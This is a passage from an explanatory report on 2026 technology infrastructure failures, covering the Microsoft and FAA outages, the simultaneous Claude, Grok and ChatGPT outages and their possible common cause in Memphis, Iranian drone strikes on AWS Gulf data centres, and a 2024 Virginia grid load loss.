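A company could also protect itself by running on two clouds, but this is expensive. Each cloud has its own databases, login systems and tools, so the company needs two versions of much of its software and staff who understand both. It has to keep the data in sync and pay to move it between clouds. It also needs a mechanism for switching, which can itself fail. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Workday, a supplier of business software, had an outage on 13 November 2026 that affected more than 10,000 companies,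 caused by an unintended connection between its disaster-recovery system and its live databases.

For most companies, a second region with the same provider seems a better purchase than a second cloud provider. It is far simpler to run, and it would have kept data available during the Amazon outage, provided the company could redirect users without signing in through Virginia. Neither option would have helped with Cloudflare's fault if traffic still passed through Cloudflare's filter. ThousandEyes recommends several clouds only for truly critical workloads, along with tested switching procedures and a way to operate with reduced functions. That seems sensible for an individual company, but it leaves the social problem largely in place, because a company that pays for independence also makes a simultaneous failure less harmful to everyone else and isn't paid for that benefit.

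### Microsoft and US air traffic, November 2026

On 12 November 2026 Microsoft had an outage that closely resembled Amazon's. It lasted almost 24 hours, according to the final report as summarised in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Exchange Online, the company's email service, was affected most, but Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) also lists the company's AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, among the affected services.

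The fault began with a July update to the gateway servers that carry traffic to Exchange. Under heavy load, the update made processor cores compete for the same lock, which lets only one core use a resource at a time. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that Microsoft had load-tested the update, but on weaker servers with fewer cores, where the problem was milder. The defect did no visible harm for more than three months. Then three ordinary conditions coincided: nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, the Teams chat service had moved its traffic onto the same gateway, and North American use reached its daily peak. Microsoft attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue in its preliminary report, but to planned maintenance in its final one.

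As servers failed, their traffic moved to the remaining ones and overloaded those too, until more than 80% had stopped responding. In *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure*, Madory (2026) tracked the outage using traffic data from broadband providers. Half of the 32 locations that went offline had lost more than half their normal traffic within 14 minutes. Microsoft partitions its network to contain such failures, but the partitions did not stop this one. Teams was less affected than email because it could move to another gateway.

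Recovery was slow for much the same reason as at Amazon. Phones and computers kept trying to reconnect, which pushed attempts as high as 68% above normal, while responses fell to about 73% below normal. Servers that came back failed again under the backlog of requests. Microsoft also could not quickly undo a change made months earlier, so its engineers had to write a new update.

The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States for more than four hours. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that heavy data traffic, with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, destabilised old network equipment. The disturbance affected 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft en route. The FAA traced it to two small sites, in Texas and Arkansas, and the network stabilised once the contractor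 L3Harris blocked both. Reuters' *L3Harris blames router ‘incompatibility’ in US ground stop* (2026) reports that the disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers.

L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre. The FAA says the flood began in routers made by a subsidiary of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). HPE disputes that its equipment was at fault, saying the device performed "exactly as it was configured" (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). The FAA's head told Congress that a contractor accidentally set off the stoppage while trying to solve a network problem (Chappell, 2026, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*). Whoever is right about the router, the effect spread because of the network's design. The FAA's backup communications ran on the same network as the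 main ones (Roda, *When nobody checks the work*).

### Whether AI is making outages more common

United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and Apple also had outages within days, and some observers blamed AI. *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) sets out the argument that AI tools are finding old security flaws faster than ever, so companies rush out repairs with less testing, often in the middle of the working week. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said its tools were finding bugs at a "breakneck" speed and that the company had to deploy fixes almost at once. A related worry is that AI writes and applies changes faster than people can check them.

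The mechanism is plausible, and hurried repairs have caused outages before. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare changed its filtering software to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The change broke more than a quarter of Cloudflare's web traffic for about 25 minutes.

However, the two largest failures of November 2026 are poor evidence for the claim. Microsoft's defect came from a tested update that had run for months, and Nadella attributed the outage to a latent bug and a "perfect storm" of events. The FAA was replacing old telephone lines at the time of its failure. Roda reports that neither failure had been linked to AI by 25 November. He adds that officials had not connected the flight stoppage with the FAA's new AI planning system, which had gone nationwide three days earlier. Kerravala, who counted six outages in six days, found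 no sign that any were related. Such a cluster can also arise by chance, and reporters look harder for outages after a big one.

To test the claim, we would need to know how many changes companies make and what fraction of them cause an outage. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month and one in 500 causes an outage, so it has two outages a month. If AI triples the number of changes and each remains as safe as before, the company will have six. If hurried testing also doubles the failure rate, it will have twelve. More testing would address the higher failure rate, but addressing the larger number of changes would require making fewer of them or containing failures better. Barmann's article gives neither figure, so for now the claim rests mainly on what executives and security experts say about their own work.

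## The overlapping ChatGPT, Claude and Grok outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within about 80 minutes of one another. Each company gave only a sentence or two about its own service, and none said whether the failures were connected. By contrast, when a fault at Cloudflare cut off ChatGPT and Claude the previous November, Cloudflare explained the cause the same day. In the September outages, the most likely link is between Claude and Grok, because Anthropic, which makes Claude, rents computers in Memphis, Tennessee, from the company that makes Grok.

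### What the companies reported

Grok, which belongs to SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI, was down for about three and a half hours from 6:30 am Pacific time, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). SpaceXAI blamed "an outage at our Memphis compute center" and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", meaning other companies that use its machines. It did not name them or say what had broken.

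Anthropic reported errors in several Claude models for just under three hours. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the cause was "an infrastructure issue" (*All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now*). OpenAI said a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for about 34 minutes. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) adds that OpenAI later recorded a second period of errors without giving a cause.

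| Service | Start (Pacific time) | End | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 or about 6:30 | 9:16 | "Infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 | about 10:07 | Outage at Memphis |
| ChatGPT, first problem | 7:43 | 8:17 | Routing error |
| ChatGPT, second problem | unclear | 9:55 | None |

The published start times conflict. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure but gives Claude a start time seven minutes earlier. It also says OpenAI's errors began shortly before 8:00, which could be when OpenAI first posted about the routing error or when the second problem began. A start time on a status page can be when the company noticed the fault, when it told the public, or a later estimate, so a seven-minute gap doesn't establish which service failed first.

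The length of the overlap is uncertain for the same reason. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes. That is exactly the time from the start of ChatGPT's routing error to Claude's recovery, so Ticong seems to have counted ChatGPT as failing throughout. If ChatGPT worked normally between its two problems, the overlap was shorter, but still at least 34 minutes.

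The failures were also partial. Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku, seemed to keep working, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are down* (2026). Some people reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google did not acknowledge an incident.

### Anthropic's lease in Memphis

The business link between Anthropic and SpaceX was public before the outage. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* reported that Anthropic raised several customer usage limits at the same time, which suggests it wanted the machines at least partly to answer users' requests rather than to train new models.

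SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe the deal in its prospectus. Under the terms quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a discount for the first two months, for capacity at Colossus 1 and a newer data centre, Colossus II. Either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

The terms have since changed. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October, describes two agreements that together cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. The 90-day exit remains, but neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

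SpaceX originally wanted Colossus 1 for Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the building to its other data centres. *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that the other two sites are more than ten miles away and that Musk had talked about possibly taking the capacity back if computing power became very scarce.

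The lease therefore exposes Anthropic to two risks. The first is that SpaceX, which is both its landlord and a competitor, ends the deal. Anthropic would then have about three months to move, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, points out that the notice dates come before the replacement capacity is due. Ending the deal would lose SpaceX a lot of revenue, though. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that renting computers to Anthropic and Google now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. The second risk is a fault in Memphis, and a notice period offers no protection against that.

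### Was there a common cause?

Many people first suspected a large cloud or network company. Smartprix's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Cursor, and Other AI Apps are Down* called a problem with Microsoft's cloud, Azure, the leading theory that day, but noted that nobody had confirmed it. CircleID, citing checks by the technology site Ars Technica, says that Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare had reported no major incidents at the time. Status pages can miss small faults, so the lack of reports doesn't rule out a problem at one of these companies.

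The pattern of failures is better evidence against this theory. A fault in a network that carries traffic to all three companies should have hit them at about the same time, but ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude. Such a fault should also have blocked requests to every Claude model, including Haiku. A fault among the machines that run particular models fits the reports better.

The evidence that Memphis was the common cause of the Claude and Grok outages is that the two services failed within minutes of each other, Anthropic was renting machines from SpaceXAI, and SpaceXAI said the outage had affected its partners. Google had also signed a large lease, but Bavto (2026) reports that Google's payments were not due to start until October. Anthropic is thus the obvious candidate for an affected partner, although SpaceXAI may have had smaller customers.

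Claude's partial failure fits this account too. Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing Memphis would have removed only some of its capacity. Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, which Anthropic could have achieved by moving work to other sites. But a software error in the system that serves Anthropic's larger models could have produced the same pattern. CircleID reports that Anthropic said it had found the cause and deployed a fix, which could mean either that it repaired its own software or that it sent requests elsewhere.

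If Anthropic had Colossus 1 to itself, a failure in that building would explain Claude's outage but not Grok's. A single fault could have stopped both Claude and Grok only if it was at Colossus II, where both companies had capacity, or in something the sites share, such as a network link or management software. "Our Memphis compute center" could refer to any of these. WIRED reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned an outside cause in its comments that day.

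Users of one failed chatbot may also have switched to another and overloaded it. *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), from the anonymous blog The AI Downside, raised this kind of cascade as a partial explanation. A slower version happened earlier in 2026, when Claude failed under what Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* described as a surge of new users during a campaign to leave ChatGPT. On 3 September, however, Claude and Grok failed too close together for either one's users to have brought down the other. Extra load is a more plausible cause of ChatGPT's problems, which began more than an hour later. OpenAI blamed the first problem on routing. Heavy traffic can expose a routing error, but OpenAI did not say that it had. OpenAI gave no cause for the second problem, so overload remains possible there.

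The last explanation is coincidence, and a rough calculation shows that it is much more plausible for ChatGPT than for the other two. Suppose that each service has 50 outages a year at random times, or about one a week. There are then 50 × 50 = 2,500 ways to pair a Claude outage with a Grok outage. For a given pair to start within seven minutes of each other, the second has to fall in a 14-minute window out of the 525,600 minutes in a year. The expected number of such coincidences is

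2,500 × 14 / 525,600 ≈ 0.07 a year,

or about one in 15 years. But if each Claude outage lasts 173 minutes, as this one did, a ChatGPT outage will start during a Claude outage

2,500 × 173 / 525,600 ≈ 0.8 times a year.

Real outages aren't spread evenly, because engineers make most changes during working hours, when demand is also highest. If every outage fell in the busiest quarter of the week, both figures would be four times as high, so the near-simultaneous start would happen about once every four years and the looser overlap about three times a year. Doubling the number of outages at each company would multiply both figures by four again. Claude and Grok could therefore have failed together by chance, but that is a rather weak explanation when a known shared site had failed that morning.

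ChatGPT's outage needs less explanation. Rigsby's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages* noted that ChatGPT had already had one outage that Monday. ChatGPT and Claude had also been down together before Anthropic rented anything in Memphis. LADbible's *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage* (2026) covered a joint outage on 20 April 2026, and Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reported one in June 2024 in which the search service Perplexity also failed.

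The Claude and Grok outages seem more likely than not to have had a common cause at Memphis, and the ChatGPT outage seems likely to have had a separate one. None of the three companies appears to have published a fuller explanation, so both judgements rest on the timing of the outages and a few short statements.

### What happened to Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several companies, which in principle protects them when one company has an outage. This didn't help much on 3 September because Cursor relied on both Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Smartprix listed Cursor among the services that stopped responding.

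Cursor had also just lost OpenAI's models as a possible backup. On 28 August, six days before the outage, The Information (2026) reported that OpenAI was pulling them from Cursor, which SpaceX had by then acquired. Cursor said the models were a tiny part of its business. They would have been an imperfect backup because ChatGPT had its own problems that morning, but those problems were the least likely to share a cause with Grok's.

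A programmer who used Claude in Cursor and kept Grok in reserve thus depended on SpaceX, which owned the tool, the reserve model and some of the computers behind the main model. Only the first two dependencies would have been obvious from the product.

Claude and Grok were down together for about 2 hours 46 minutes. That is roughly three times the overlap expected in a whole year, by the earlier formula, for two unrelated providers that are each down 1% of the time. One morning is too little data to measure their shared risk, but someone who had bought the second subscription assuming the two fail independently would have good reason to reconsider.

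Separate failures at the same hour leave a customer just as stuck as a shared one, as CircleID points out, but the cause affects what the customer should do next. If the overlap was chance, Grok is still a reasonable backup for Claude, and a similar overlap may not happen again for years. If Claude and Grok both failed because of a problem in Memphis, the customer should find a backup that runs somewhere else.

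Even an independent backup has to be ready to use. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow to see whether staff can finish the same task with the backup, without asking for new access, rewriting their instructions or waiting for an engineer. This test takes little effort and would catch most practical obstacles. It would not reveal that both models rely on the same data centre, because the backup will pass whenever Memphis is working.

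For some tasks, a smaller model from the same provider may be a better fallback than a rival's large one. Haiku apparently stayed up, which shows that one company's models don't always fail together, and a team that already has an Anthropic account needs no new contract to use it. This fallback would not help if Anthropic's login system or the network in front of it failed.

### What would settle the question

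Three kinds of disclosure would probably be enough to settle the question. Anthropic could say which data centres were serving the affected Claude models at 6:23 that morning. SpaceXAI could say which of its sites failed and, if its customers agreed, which of them had machines there. All three companies could publish post-mortems showing when requests began to fail at each site. If the first failed Claude requests had all gone to Memphis, that would largely resolve the matter. OpenAI's traffic figures for the hour before its routing error would show whether users leaving Claude and Grok had added much load.

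Anthropic has published this sort of detail before. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about faults in August and September 2025, gives the share of requests that went to the wrong servers, including the share in the worst hour. Its reports on ordinary outages give less detail. *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*, about a disruption in October 2025, attributes the problem to an "upstream provider error" without naming the provider. A customer could tell that Anthropic had a supplier problem but not whether the backup service used the same supplier.

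Companies have decent reasons for some of this reticence. A list of the buildings that run each model would help an attacker choose a target, and contracts often forbid either side from discussing the other. Serving locations can also change from hour to hour as companies move work around, so a published list might soon be wrong. But a company could keep the addresses secret and still tell its business customers, in confidence, what share of its serving capacity depends on any one site or landlord, and whether it could carry its normal load without the largest one. With that information from two providers, a customer could at least roughly estimate the risk the two share.

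Most of what outsiders know about the Memphis link comes from disclosures required by securities law. Both companies were selling shares, so they had to describe the lease to investors. But Cape Fear Advisors reports that SpaceX cited the 90-day exit clause as its reason for not filing the agreements themselves, so the clause that made the lease less secure for Anthropic also helped keep the details private. The prospectuses cover what the contract costs and when it can end, because investors need to know both, but not which services stop when a building loses power.

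Without a proper account of the outages, errors have already entered the public record. OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, dates the outages to June 2024 and names Azure as a possible cause. Anyone who relied on it to estimate how often rival AI services fail together would get the year wrong and might blame the wrong supplier.

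## The drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf, March 2026

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli air strikes that had begun in late February. AWS said the attacks damaged buildings and disrupted power, and that fighting the fires caused water damage (Fortune, 2026). According to Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. Six months later, AWS told customers that some of their data was permanently lost.

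### Losing one zone, then two

AWS's UAE region has three availability zones. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), a copy of AWS's status updates, shows that they did not fail together. At about 4:30 pm local time on 1 March, objects struck a data centre in one zone and started a fire. The fire department cut the power to the building and its backup generators.

For the next 17 hours, the region mostly worked as designed. AWS moved traffic to the other two zones, and its main storage service, S3, ran normally because AWS had built it to survive the loss of one zone. Some customers had to wait for new machines because those leaving the damaged zone were competing for space in the other two.

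At about 10 am on 2 March, AWS reported trouble in a second UAE zone. Many attempts to save or fetch S3 files now failed, and nobody could start a new machine anywhere in the region. The Bahrain site failed at almost the same time. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a similar log, shows AWS's first notice about Bahrain three minutes before its notice about the second UAE zone.

The third UAE zone had not been hit, and machines already running there kept going. But S3, the DynamoDB database and the management console ran across all three zones, and they failed for customers in the third zone too.

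A common database design shows why an undamaged zone can be of so little use. The database keeps a copy of each record in three zones and accepts a change only when two of them have stored it, so it can still accept changes if one zone fails. If two fail, the third has power and a complete copy but must reject changes, because it can't detect whether the others have failed or are only disconnected and still accepting changes. AWS did not say whether its services follow this exact rule. Its engineers rewrote some of the software so that S3 could run on the remaining infrastructure, and by 3 March customers could save and retrieve new files. Many older files were still inaccessible on the damaged equipment.

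### Why an attacker defeats the usual redundancy

Separate zones protect better against accidents than against attacks. Suppose that each of three zones has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident that destroys it. The chance of losing at least two in the same year is then about 3 × 0.001², or 1 in 330,000. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance per year that an enemy attacks the region's data centres in a war, and that half of such attacks disable at least two zones. War then adds a 1 in 200 chance of losing at least two, more than 1,600 times the chance from accidents. These numbers are invented, but war would still be the larger risk if it were a hundred times less likely. If a fourth zone let the service survive the loss of any two, accidents would be far less likely to stop it, but an attacker would need only another drone or two.

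Iran did not need to know which buildings belonged to which zone, because any two large AWS sites in the country had a good chance of being in different zones.

The usual emergency advice also assumes that the outage is an accident. After the first strike, AWS told customers to use the region's other zones, one of which failed the next morning. It gave the same advice in Bahrain, where two zones were still working. A log kept by the networking company Alkira, *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), records problems in a second Bahrain zone on about 23 March. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) dates the loss of that zone to April and reports that it took the whole region offline.

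*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) attributes the failure of standard recovery plans to simultaneous strikes. But the 17-hour gap in the UAE suggests that some customers had time to move elsewhere. About an hour and a half after the first strike, Snowflake, a data company that runs on AWS, told customers with copies in other locations to switch to them (Snowflake, *AWS*, 2026).

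### From one night to never

Christian lists three large banks among those that reported outages: Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank. The payment companies Hubpay and Alaan also had outages, as did Careem, a ride-hailing and food delivery app. AWS's list of affected services included SageMaker, which companies use to build and run machine-learning models, but the best-documented harm was to banking, payments and deliveries.

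AWS's estimates of the recovery time kept growing.

| Date in 2026 | What AWS told customers |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Restoring the first UAE zone would take several hours |
| 2 March | Recovery would take at least a day |
| 30 April | The UAE region could not reliably support customers' applications |
| 15 September | Data held only in one UAE zone, or only in Bahrain, could not be restored |

Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) adds that AWS stopped billing customers in both regions and waived about $150 million in charges for March alone. Neither measure compensated customers for lost business or lost data.

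AWS said in its September notices that the damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. For the UAE, it said it was replacing equipment and would report "in the coming months". In the UAE notice, reproduced in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*, AWS also listed the third zone as affected, without explaining what had changed since March, when it described that zone as working normally.

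Customers' recovery times varied far more than the damage did. Tech Newsday reports that Careem moved to other AWS regions overnight. The software company Kong had moved all its services to a backup region by 3 March, according to *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), though that region was also in the Middle East. The monitoring service Grafana Cloud still listed its UAE service as down on 27 May, according to *Complete outage in prod-me-central-1* (2026). By then its security certificates were about to expire, and because of the outage it could not install the replacements on every load balancer.

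AWS said that most customers had resumed work in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. It did not say how many had lost data. Whether a customer recovered overnight or never recovered seems to have depended mainly on whether it had a usable copy of its data elsewhere, and very little on how fast AWS could repair a building.

### Iran's reasons and what is known

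AWS confirmed the two direct hits in the UAE and the damage in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Iranian news agency Fars said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in the enemy's military and intelligence work. This wording suggests that Iran may not have known what the site was being used for.

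The US military uses AWS. Kahn cites reports that it used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during its strikes on Iran. But AWS has regions around the world, and Kahn cites no evidence that the three data centres handled military work. AWS declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and it is not publicly known whether the attacks affected any military computing.

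Iran's later claims are harder to check. On 31 March the Guards threatened 18 companies, including Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Nvidia, accusing them of supplying targeting data for assassinations. The Guards then claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai and Amazon's in Bahrain, but IntelliNews could not verify this. In July the Guards said they had "attacked and destroyed" the Bahrain data centre, but AWS's status page did not confirm it, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

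There is independent evidence of damage, however. ICTbusiness reports that European Space Agency satellite images showed damage at two sites in Bahrain, one of which houses AWS equipment. Together with AWS's statement that several zones were damaged, the images make repeated hits on Bahrain likely, but they don't establish that any site was destroyed.

### Copies abroad and the cables that reach them

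AWS eventually told customers to restore their systems in the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific. The neighbouring region, Bahrain, was a poor place for a backup because the same war reached both countries within a day. A backup there would probably have worked for the first three weeks, long enough for a customer to make another copy elsewhere if they realised that Bahrain might fail too.

Using a more distant data centre adds delay. Light in a fibre travels about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip to a zone 100 km away takes about a millisecond. Dubai to Frankfurt is nearly 5,000 km, so the round trip takes at least 48 milliseconds. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot would not notice, but a banking program that makes 100 requests in a row to a database that far away would take almost five seconds longer. Companies can avoid this delay by keeping the program and the database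 in the same place and sending copies abroad in the background, but they then lose whatever changed in the last seconds or minutes before a strike.

A copy abroad also makes users in the Gulf depend on undersea cables. According to Kahn, 17 cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. The Strait of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Gulf, is a second bottleneck. By 9 March Iran had closed the strait, which also disrupted helium supplies to chip factories. The Houthi movement in Yemen was also renewing its threats in the Red Sea. Doug Madory, the analyst who later tracked Microsoft's November outage, said that closing both passages at once "would be a globally disruptive event".

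Closing a strait to ships leaves the seabed cables intact but keeps repair ships away, so a break from a dragging anchor, normally routine to repair, could last for months. Kahn describes a threat to the cables but no actual break. The cable risk is a weak argument against keeping a copy of the data in Europe, because a cable fault delays access to the data, while a fire in the only data centre can destroy it. It is a better argument against running a hospital or a payment system entirely from abroad.

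### When the law keeps data at home

Some customers could not follow AWS's advice without risking heavy fines. Christian explains that many government agencies, banks and healthcare providers in the region have to keep their data within national borders. They risked losing the data if they did not copy it to London or Frankfurt. Christian names no organisation that lost data for this reason, so the size of the problem is unclear.

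Governments adopt such rules because data stored abroad is subject to foreign courts and police, and a foreign government could order a provider to withhold it. But in a small country the rules limit how far apart the copies can be. Bahrain's main island is about 50 km long, shorter than the maximum distance AWS allows between zones in one region. A second cloud provider in the same country would satisfy the law and protect against a fault at AWS, but it would be exposed to the same war. Iran had threatened several of AWS's competitors by name.

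The most practical compromise is probably to let regulated organisations keep an encrypted copy of their data abroad and the keys at home, with spare keys somewhere safe, such as an embassy. The foreign host could not read the data, although it could still refuse to return it. Christian expects that governments may have to allow foreign backups in the long run. They would need to do so before an attack, since nobody can copy data out of a building that has lost power.

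For most companies, storing a copy abroad is a cheap precaution, because they pay for storage but not for idle machines. After an attack, however, they have to find machines while thousands of others are looking too. This happened on a small scale on 1 March, when companies rushed for capacity in the two surviving UAE zones. A payment company that can't wait needs machines already running in the second region, which can nearly double its computing bill.

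### Protecting the buildings, and the UAE's AI campus

Backups protect data much better than computing capacity. A company can copy a model to another continent in hours, but it still needs thousands of accelerators there to run it. The owner of a very large AI data centre therefore has more reason than a bank to protect the building itself.

Data centres are difficult to protect from drones because much of their essential equipment stands in the open. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who points out that destroying some of the chillers can take a whole site offline. Thicker walls around the servers would not prevent that. Even an underground data centre has to release its heat somewhere, and it usually gets its electricity from outside. Air defence could protect the exposed parts, but interceptors are expensive, some drones will get through, and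 the army may want the same interceptors for air bases and cities.

The UAE is considering most of these measures for a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati company G42. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources, says the project will probably become a network of sites across the country instead of a single ten-square-mile campus. Officials are also considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, extra power and cooling, and underground halls, with the most sensitive data stored inside mountains. The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, will go ahead with some added protection. It is near an air base that hosts American troops, and Iran's armed forces named it as a potential target in a video released in April.

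Spreading the campus out would limit what one attack could destroy, but it would require more power lines, cooling plants and guards. Separate sites can easily answer different users' requests, but training one large model across them requires very fast links. SpaceX reportedly struggled to connect its Memphis data centres over little more than ten miles.

It is uncertain how far the strikes have changed the plans. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not find out how close the government was to a final decision or what the changes would cost. ПРАЙМ's *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI paused its plan to lease a huge data centre in the UAE after the damage to similar sites, though OpenAI spoke of "good progress". Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle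 East data centers* reports that OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the campus but had signed no lease more than a year after the announcement in May 2025. About nine months of that delay came before the war, so the strikes can't be the whole explanation. The effect shows more clearly at the developer Pure Data Centre Group, which paused its planned investments in the region and, according to Tech Newsday, gave the continuing uncertainty as its reason.

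## Data centres and the power grid: the Virginia load loss of July 2024

The power grid that supplies data centres is also affected by how they respond to faults. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a fault on one transmission line in Virginia caused six brief dips in voltage. Data centres in the area switched to backup power, which removed about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand from the grid, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Most of that demand did not return for hours.

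The main account is *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards. The review gives the location only as the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers roughly the eastern half of the continent. PJM, which runs the part of that grid between New Jersey and Chicago, identifies the area as the territory of the utility Dominion. NERC attributes all the lost demand to data centres but does not say how much of it came from AI.

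### Six dips in 82 seconds

A lightning arrestor, a device that diverts surges to the ground, failed and caused a short circuit. Circuit breakers disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. Many short circuits are temporary, for example when a branch touches a wire and falls away, so utilities set breakers to reconnect the line automatically to check whether the fault has gone. On this line, the breakers at each end were set to try three times. This fault was permanent, so each attempt recreated the short circuit and pulled the local voltage down to between 25% and 40% of normal until the breakers disconnected the line again.

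| Dip | Time after the first | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 42 ms | Arrestor fails |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 66 ms | Both ends reconnect together |
| 3 | 15.9 s | 58 ms | End A, second attempt |
| 4 | 21.3 s | 50 ms | End B, second attempt |
| 5 | 76.2 s | 66 ms | End A, third attempt |
| 6 | 81.7 s | 59 ms | End B, third attempt |

NERC's figures are consistent with one another except in how they label the third voltage dip. The dip is linked to the third reconnection attempt in the text, but is listed as the second attempt at end A in the table. The two descriptions agree if the simultaneous first attempts are counted separately. The voltage was low for only about a third of a second in total.

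### Why the demand stayed away

Data centres protect their computers with an uninterruptible power supply, which takes over the moment the grid voltage drops. NERC found three main patterns in how these systems behave. In one, ordinary battery systems return the computers to the grid once the voltage recovers, so the grid loses their demand only briefly. In another, a heavy flywheel supplies power while a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch the site back to the grid by hand.

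The third pattern caused most of the load loss. Some data centres count voltage dips and switch to backup power if too many occur close together, typically three within a minute. They stay on backup power until someone reconnects them manually. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) calls this the "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. In Virginia, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW, or 84% of the total load lost, left the grid at that moment.

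If the sites had been set to disconnect on the fourth dip, they would have stayed connected only about five seconds longer. The scheme would not have disconnected them at all if it had required five dips within a minute, because no five dips came that close together. The utility could also have prevented the disconnections by leaving more time between its attempts, and NERC advises grid companies to consider data centres when they choose those intervals.

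It is reasonable to count dips, because several in a row may mean that the supply is about to fail, and each switch to battery uses some of the charge. Returning to grid power manually gives an engineer time to check that the grid is stable. The problem arose because many sites responded this way to the same dips at the same time.

Shalin Savalia, an AWS engineer who designs data-centre power systems, argues in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, giving a personal view, that no individual setting was wrong, but that sites reacted alike because companies had copied reference designs from campus to campus. This is a common-cause failure, like the loss of oil pressure in all three of the airliner's engines. The arrestor was the root cause, but the similar settings turned a fault on one line into the loss of a whole group of customers. NERC describes the setting of three dips in a minute as typical,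 not universal, so the sites were not all identical.

### What happens when demand vanishes

A grid has to produce almost exactly as much power as its customers use. When demand drops suddenly, the generators still receive the same steam, gas or water, and the surplus energy makes them spin faster. This raises the frequency of the alternating current above its normal 60 cycles a second (60 Hz). In July 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle.

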